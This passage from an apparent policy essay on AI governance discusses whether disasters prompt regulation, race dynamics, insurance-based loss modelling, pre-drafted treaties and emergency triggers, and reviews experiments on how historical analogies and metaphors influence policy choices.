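The same article supports the paper's point about preparation. Before the crisis, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed an agency to protect consumers of financial products, and Congress included it in the Dodd-Frank Act. Proposals for public and postal banking got serious attention only years later, when Congress had lost interest in reform. In his separate report, Ramzanali warns that after an AI crash Congress could again pass quick measures and set aside broader reforms that take time to design.

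Sitaraman and Ramzanali most admire the New Deal banking reforms, which insured deposits and placed simple limits on what banks could do. Congress passed them in June 1933, almost four years after the stock market crash of 1929, following thousands of bank failures and a change of president. A long crisis may therefore give legislators more time to write good rules than a short one does.

Rules that are good for some countries may also be bad for others. Developing economies suffered from the 2008 crisis but had little influence over the rules that followed, because rich countries dominated the institutions that wrote them. Most countries have no frontier AI developer and could be in the same position.

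A larger sample gives little reason to expect reform after a disaster. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, examined 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress in reducing disaster risks from 1 to 5. They compared changes in these ratings with the number of floods, storms and other events in each country, and the deaths and losses these caused. Ratings improved slightly less in countries with more frequent or severe disasters, though the relationship was weak. Chile and Japan had disasters of similar severity by their own historical standards, but Chile's rating rose by 0.85 points while Japan's barely changed.

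Governments may rate themselves too generously, and floods are more familiar than AI accidents. The study also covers national policy, not treaties. Still, it counts the disasters that led to no policy change, which people tend to leave out when they remember Chernobyl. The variation between countries fits the Chatham House view that other conditions decide the outcome, but it doesn't show that preparation is the condition that matters.

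### When a disaster speeds up the race

A disaster might even encourage countries to develop AI faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence. In a simplified version of its reasoning, *V* is the value to a country of winning, *S* is the value of coming second, *D* is what an AI disaster would cost each country, and *p* is the chance that the winner causes one. The advantage of winning over losing is

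(*V* − *pD*) − (*S* − *pD*) = *V* − *S*.

The cost of the disaster cancels out. A warning shot may convince both countries that *D* is ten times as large as they thought, but each would still prefer to win. If a country also believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the two probabilities differ and the advantage becomes

*V* − *S* + (*p*ᵣ − *p*ₒ)*D*,

where *p*ᵣ is the chance of disaster if the rival wins and *p*ₒ is the chance if the country itself wins. Now a larger *D* gives it a stronger reason to hurry.

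This is a problem for the Chatham House argument that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it harms all major powers equally, because in the model equal harm leaves the race unchanged. But the formula compares only winning with losing. Both countries could also stop, and that becomes more attractive as *D* grows, provided each can check that the other has stopped. The paper on the race also accepts that a severe enough warning shot could work if it led governments to adopt new rules on liability, which would change what each side stands to gain. So a disaster might bring rivals to an agreement, but they would already need a way to check compliance, and China currently refuses inspections.

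### Harm without a focusing event

Globalisation never produced a focusing event, because American factories closed one at a time. If AI affects jobs at the pace seen so far in call centres, a government may never feel compelled to act. A plan that waits for a crisis would then help with cyberattacks and market panics but do nothing for displaced workers.

Some disagreements would also persist after a crisis. The Oxford Law Blogs post observes that financial supervisors at least agreed after 2008 that they wanted stability, while regulators of digital technology share no such aim. After a serious AI accident, one government might want slower development, another might want its own companies to catch up, and a third might want to keep access to foreign models.

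### The case for acting first

Rules written after a disaster protect people only from later ones. That may be acceptable for a faulty product or a limited cyberattack, because courts can award compensation and engineers can repair the system. But no one can recall an engineered virus once it has spread around the world, or compensate the people it has killed. The faster AI improves, the less time there may be between a first warning and a worse disaster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that very rapid progress would make early preparation far more urgent, and recommends emergency plans for several extreme scenarios and better medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks.

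It is hard to know which rules to write before a crisis has happened. The EU's first draft of its AI Act, for example, did not anticipate general-purpose models. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest that the US government could learn about disasters that have not occurred by asking insurers to put a price on them.

Their model is the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Insurers had little data from which to price terrorism, so the government agreed to share extreme losses. Suppose an insurer faces $700 million in claims after an attack and must pay the first $200 million itself, and the government covers 80 percent of the remaining $500 million. The government pays $400 million and the insurer pays $300 million in total. The Treasury can later recover some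 or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

Each year the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. Since 2017, insurers with $10 million or more in relevant premiums have had to answer, and at least 90 percent do. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within a week. A third party combines the answers so that the government sees only anonymous totals. Modelled losses from one attack on nuclear power stations exceeded $240 billion.

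Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. Security planners already run war games about AI disasters, but these seldom produce systematic loss estimates. Insurers' statisticians regularly make such estimates, with their employers' money at stake. Their work could show which hospitals or cloud services to protect first, and might calm some exaggerated fears. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, about a third to a half of the American AI testing office's 2026 budget.

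Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could set off others in several countries, which a scenario about one site in Virginia mostly leaves out. They answer that insurers already know how to price many of the consequences, such as a long power cut, whatever the cause. This is convincing for damage to businesses but less so for a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, because insurers estimate claims on the policies they have sold, and much of the harm would fall on people and governments with no policy. The exercise also can't show how likely an event is. Even so, it is cheap enough to try, and its results would be useful whether Congress later chose strict rules or light ones.

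The terrorism programme itself came out of a crisis. Congress acted about fourteen months after the September 2001 attacks, and the annual exercise began only in 2016. Copying it for AI now would mean using a tool created in response to terrorism to prepare for a different kind of disaster.

### Treaties drafted in advance

Governments that aren't willing to agree on full rules today can still prepare measures to adopt after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, with the purpose, main duties and technical terms settled beforehand. Countries would divide the text into parts that they could adopt separately. After a cyberattack, for example, they could adopt the duty to share information without agreeing on autonomous weapons. Existing bodies would enforce the treaties where possible.

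The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. Companies had adopted HFCs to replace chemicals that the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted because they destroy the ozone layer. The amendment mainly benefits the climate, since HFCs trap heat and do little harm to ozone, although the paper describes it as protecting the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before enough countries supported it. Delegates also held informal meetings, where they could test ideas without committing their governments.

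No disaster led to the Kigali Amendment. The presidents of the United States and China had agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. The amendment therefore shows that a finished draft helps when politics change, whatever the cause. The IAEA's pre-Chernobyl guidelines are a better example of a text that became useful after a shock.

Drafting a treaty in advance won't settle the main disagreement. Wilkinson and colleagues would let countries postpone difficult questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until the treaty is about to take effect. This makes a draft easier to finish, but those questions are the reason there is no AI treaty. The Pandemic Agreement, still held up by an unfinished annex, shows the danger of postponing them. An AI draft should at least include a tested method of inspection, or negotiators will face the hardest part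 during an emergency.

### Triggers and drills

Governments can also decide in advance what will trigger their emergency powers. The Chatham House paper proposes that certain powers start automatically under defined conditions, such as when a model helps design a biological weapon. Officials could then demand data, temporarily restrict a system and contact other governments, subject to review by courts and the public. This could prevent delays like the one in Wales in autumn 2020.

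Setting the trigger requires a judgement about false alarms. If stopping a model costs *C*, stopping it would prevent a loss of *L*, and the chance of that loss is *p*, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If a week's suspension costs $200 million and a successful attack would cost $10 billion, officials should act once they think the chance of an attack exceeds 2 percent. For a catastrophe a thousand times as costly, the threshold falls to 0.002 percent, and nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence. A trigger for such dangers would have to depend on something testers can observe, such as whether a model completes a specific dangerous task. The first response should also be brief and limited, because the trigger will sometimes be wrong.

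Drills can show whether officials are able to use these plans. Chatham House asks participants in its own exercises to consider the wider consequences of the policies they choose. The paper also recommends that governments practise explaining a crisis to the public and jointly investigating its cause, because disputes about the origin of Covid-19 made cooperation harder. The conflicting federal warnings about cryptography in December 2026 would make a good exercise.

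## Do analogies change what people decide?

People who warn against misleading analogies assume that analogies affect decisions. The rival view is that people choose a policy first and then look for history to support it. For example, a senator who already wants to license AI developers might bring up nuclear weapons, while one who opposes licences might bring up electricity. If this view is right, correcting a bad comparison would improve the senator's speech but not change the policy.

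Public debate rarely shows whether an analogy shaped someone's view or was chosen to support it. In the 1980s President Reagan declared a "war on drugs", and courts began to impose longer sentences for drug crimes. The metaphor may have made those sentences seem natural, or Reagan may have spoken of war because he already wanted them. People also draw opposite lessons from the same analogy. Torsten Slok finds the comparison with globalisation reassuring, while Kos Samaras treats it as a warning.

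### The Vietnam decisions of 1965

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study why the United States went to war in Vietnam. Khong argues that analogies shaped the decision and did not merely justify it. Officials can use an analogy to define a situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response. They can also use it to assess each option's chance of success, morality and dangers.

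Three comparisons mattered most in 1965. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed anyway. In Korea in 1950, American troops pushed back a communist invasion but then advanced towards the Chinese border, and China entered the war. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated the French army, and French rule soon ended.

Munich gave officials a reason to intervene in Vietnam but little guidance on how much force to use. Korea gave them more guidance, because officials who had it in mind expected intervention to succeed but feared that too much force would bring China in again. President Johnson's choices fit both beliefs. He bombed North Vietnam and sent ground troops, but increased the pressure gradually and turned down the heavier attacks his military chiefs wanted. If officials had only wanted to sell the war to the public, they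 would not have needed a comparison that was also a reason for restraint. They also discussed Korea privately among themselves.

This is good evidence that the analogies influenced the decision, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Officials have to persuade each other in private too. Johnson also had domestic reasons to fight a limited war. He feared being blamed for losing Vietnam to communism, and he could have lost his social programmes if he had mobilised fully. Those motives alone might have led to much the same decision.

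If the analogy with Korea did guide the officials, it probably misled them about their enemy. *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that major communist powers directed the war in Korea, while the war in Vietnam had local roots.

### An invented crisis

Unlike historians, experimenters can randomly assign people different comparisons. In Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 42 political science students read about an invented international crisis and recommended what the United States should do. Some read a version with reminders of the Second World War, in which refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with reminders of Vietnam, in which refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state. These details had no bearing on what to do, but the students who read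 the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention.

Experienced people were influenced in this way too. Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

These samples are so small that they can detect only large effects, and the effects they do find are often overestimates. If half of the 42 students read each version, the averages would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation. The students also had no policy to defend, unlike a minister who has supported one for years.

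### Crime as a beast or a virus

Later experiments used more people. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 485 students how to reduce crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on Addison, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both groups saw the same crime figures. Among those who gave a suggestion, 74 percent of the "beast" group emphasised enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 percent of the "virus" group. The rest favoured social reforms such as better schools. Most students said the figures had influenced them, and only 3 percent named the metaphor.

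Four online experiments then tested how the metaphor worked. Changing a single word, from "beast" to "virus", produced a gap of 17 points. There was no gap when people only gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a text without the metaphor. In another experiment, people chose which of four subjects to investigate before giving advice. In the "beast" group, 40 percent chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the "virus" group, so an early metaphor might also affect what people learn later. But the metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the text. If AI policy works the same way, a comparison will have the most influence on officials who hear it before they know much else.

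Even in the first experiment, most readers of the "virus" version still preferred enforcement, as Maas notes in a review for the Institute for Law & AI.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then ran four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, and found no effect of the metaphor (*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, 2014). They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In the first two experiments, they also asked people for their views before and after reading, and people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read.

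Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the scoring was out of date. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, people rated one of the five options, a neighbourhood watch programme, at 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. When they counted this option as reform, the largest of the four experiments showed a gap of about 5 points in the expected direction. The change in ratings gave them a reason to reclassify the option, but the result is fragile because it depends on how that one answer is classified.

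They also ran a new experiment that offered only two options, police patrols or education, and found a gap of 7.6 points. They called it statistically significant because 54.4 percent of all choices matched the metaphor, more than expected by chance. A direct comparison of the two groups is less convincing, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time and psychologists usually require less than 5 percent.

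The table compares four of these experiments. The figures for Steen and colleagues show people's first choices under the original scoring.

| Experiment | Participants | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, students | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment, original text | 350 | 52% | 58% |
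| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In 2011 the metaphor made a bigger difference than political party, but in the two-option experiment the gap between Republicans and Democrats was about 22 points, almost three times the gap between the metaphors. Experiments on political metaphors generally find small effects, so a metaphor probably changes some people's minds, but far fewer than the first results suggested. Steen and colleagues suggest that metaphors may matter more when readers need them to understand an unfamiliar subject. Many people found AI unfamiliar in 2022, but fewer do now that more than a billion people use it.

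### Experiments about AI

Very few researchers have varied the description of AI and measured the effect on support for policy. Apparently none has compared analogies to the pandemic, the financial crisis, globalisation, nuclear technology and electricity.

An older survey experiment on rivalry with China comes closest to testing this. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of its messages barely changed Americans' preferences. The exception was a warning about the risks of an arms race, which reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. But that message combined a comparison with an argument, and the argument may have caused the drop.

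More recent work mostly varies which danger people hear about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk the least. The messages did not compare AI with different historical episodes.

Other researchers have studied metaphors for AI without measuring their effect on policy. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, held before the institute began its experiments, in which people responded to several metaphors. Interviews can show what a metaphor brings to mind, but not how many people would change their view of a law. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors that members of the public already use. Someone who calls AI a thief may support strict rules because of the metaphor, or may have chosen the metaphor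 because they already distrusted AI.

Polling suggests that many Americans already favor mandatory safety and security standards for AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the 1,007 likely voters surveyed preferred them to every alternative offered. The institute is an advocacy group, but its pollsters paired most options with the strongest objection to them, which makes the result harder to dismiss. An analogy might still affect which standards voters want, since a licence to train a model and a product-safety test could both count as mandatory.

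An experiment on the five historical comparisons would need a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who support the policy. For shares of 61.0 and 53.4 percent, as in the two-option crime experiment, *n* is about 660. Five comparisons and a neutral description would therefore take about 4,000 people. Online panels can supply that many voters, but nobody could recruit 4,000 officials who write AI policy.

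### Listing likenesses and differences

If people don't notice an analogy's influence, telling them to be careful will not help much. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, recommended a written procedure in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first list what is known, what is unclear and what they presume about the present problem. They then list how each historical case that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs.

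Neustadt and May also advised officials to ask which new facts would change their decision. They took the question from the American response to swine flu in 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, officials recalled the deadly influenza of 1918 and decided to vaccinate the whole country. Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised them, asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, but the officials did not settle the question. They vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

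The lists work best on a specific proposal. Suppose officials are considering whether the United States should share AI safety methods with China, as it sometimes shared nuclear safety methods with rivals. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on those cases, and a proposal for an AI version of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A short list might look like this.

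| | Nuclear safety and AI safety | What it means for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | An accident in one country could harm others | Each side gains if its rival is careful |
| Likeness | Explaining a complex safeguard can expose sensitive information | Complex methods require trust and close technical cooperation |
| Difference | Governments controlled the weapons, but companies own most leading AI models | Officials need the companies' agreement or a legal power over them |
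| Difference | A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes a model follow instructions better can make it more useful | Some safety methods would also help a competitor |
| Unclear | Whether a given AI safeguard works on more capable models | Each side should test a method before relying on it |

The list narrows the proposal without settling whether AI is like a nuclear weapon. Officials could begin with methods that reveal little about a model, such as procedures for handling an incident, and bring in the companies from the start.

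Someone who has already chosen a policy can fill in the columns to suit it. Even an honest list may not change the decision. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a memorandum on how Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea had a stable government, the United Nations had authorised its defence, and the enemy had openly invaded across a border. None of this was true of South Vietnam. Ball did not persuade his colleagues, and the first American combat troops landed the following March.

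### Using several comparisons, or none

Friedler and Aidinoff's advice to use several analogies has a little experimental support. In the first experiment of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people who compared the beast and virus metaphors could work out which policies each one favoured. Recognising which policies a metaphor favours may make it easier to resist, although the experiment didn't test this.

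The Vietnam case is less encouraging. Johnson and his advisers had at least three comparisons, and Ball used the French defeat to argue against sending troops. The others could dismiss that comparison because they believed the United States was stronger than France and had better motives. Having several analogies helps only if the people in charge seriously consider the ones they dislike. They could ask someone to present the best case for each comparison before anyone recommends a policy, but they could still ignore those arguments.

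Officials can also set aside historical analogies and ask about the problem itself: how fast the harm is growing, who can detect it, which existing law could stop it and whether anyone has the staff to enforce that law. People who disagree about whether AI resembles a virus or a power station can still check the same figures. This approach is probably the best starting point when data exist, as they do for cyberattacks.

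Some of those figures still have to come from history, because without past cases an official would have to guess. An official who assumes that a major law takes 22 months, for example, may be relying on the Dodd-Frank Act, and should ask whether legislators would be as frightened this time.

A policy can also rest on an analogy that nobody mentions. Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws on product-safety law. Products usually have an intended use, which may help explain why the Commission did not anticipate general-purpose models in its first draft.
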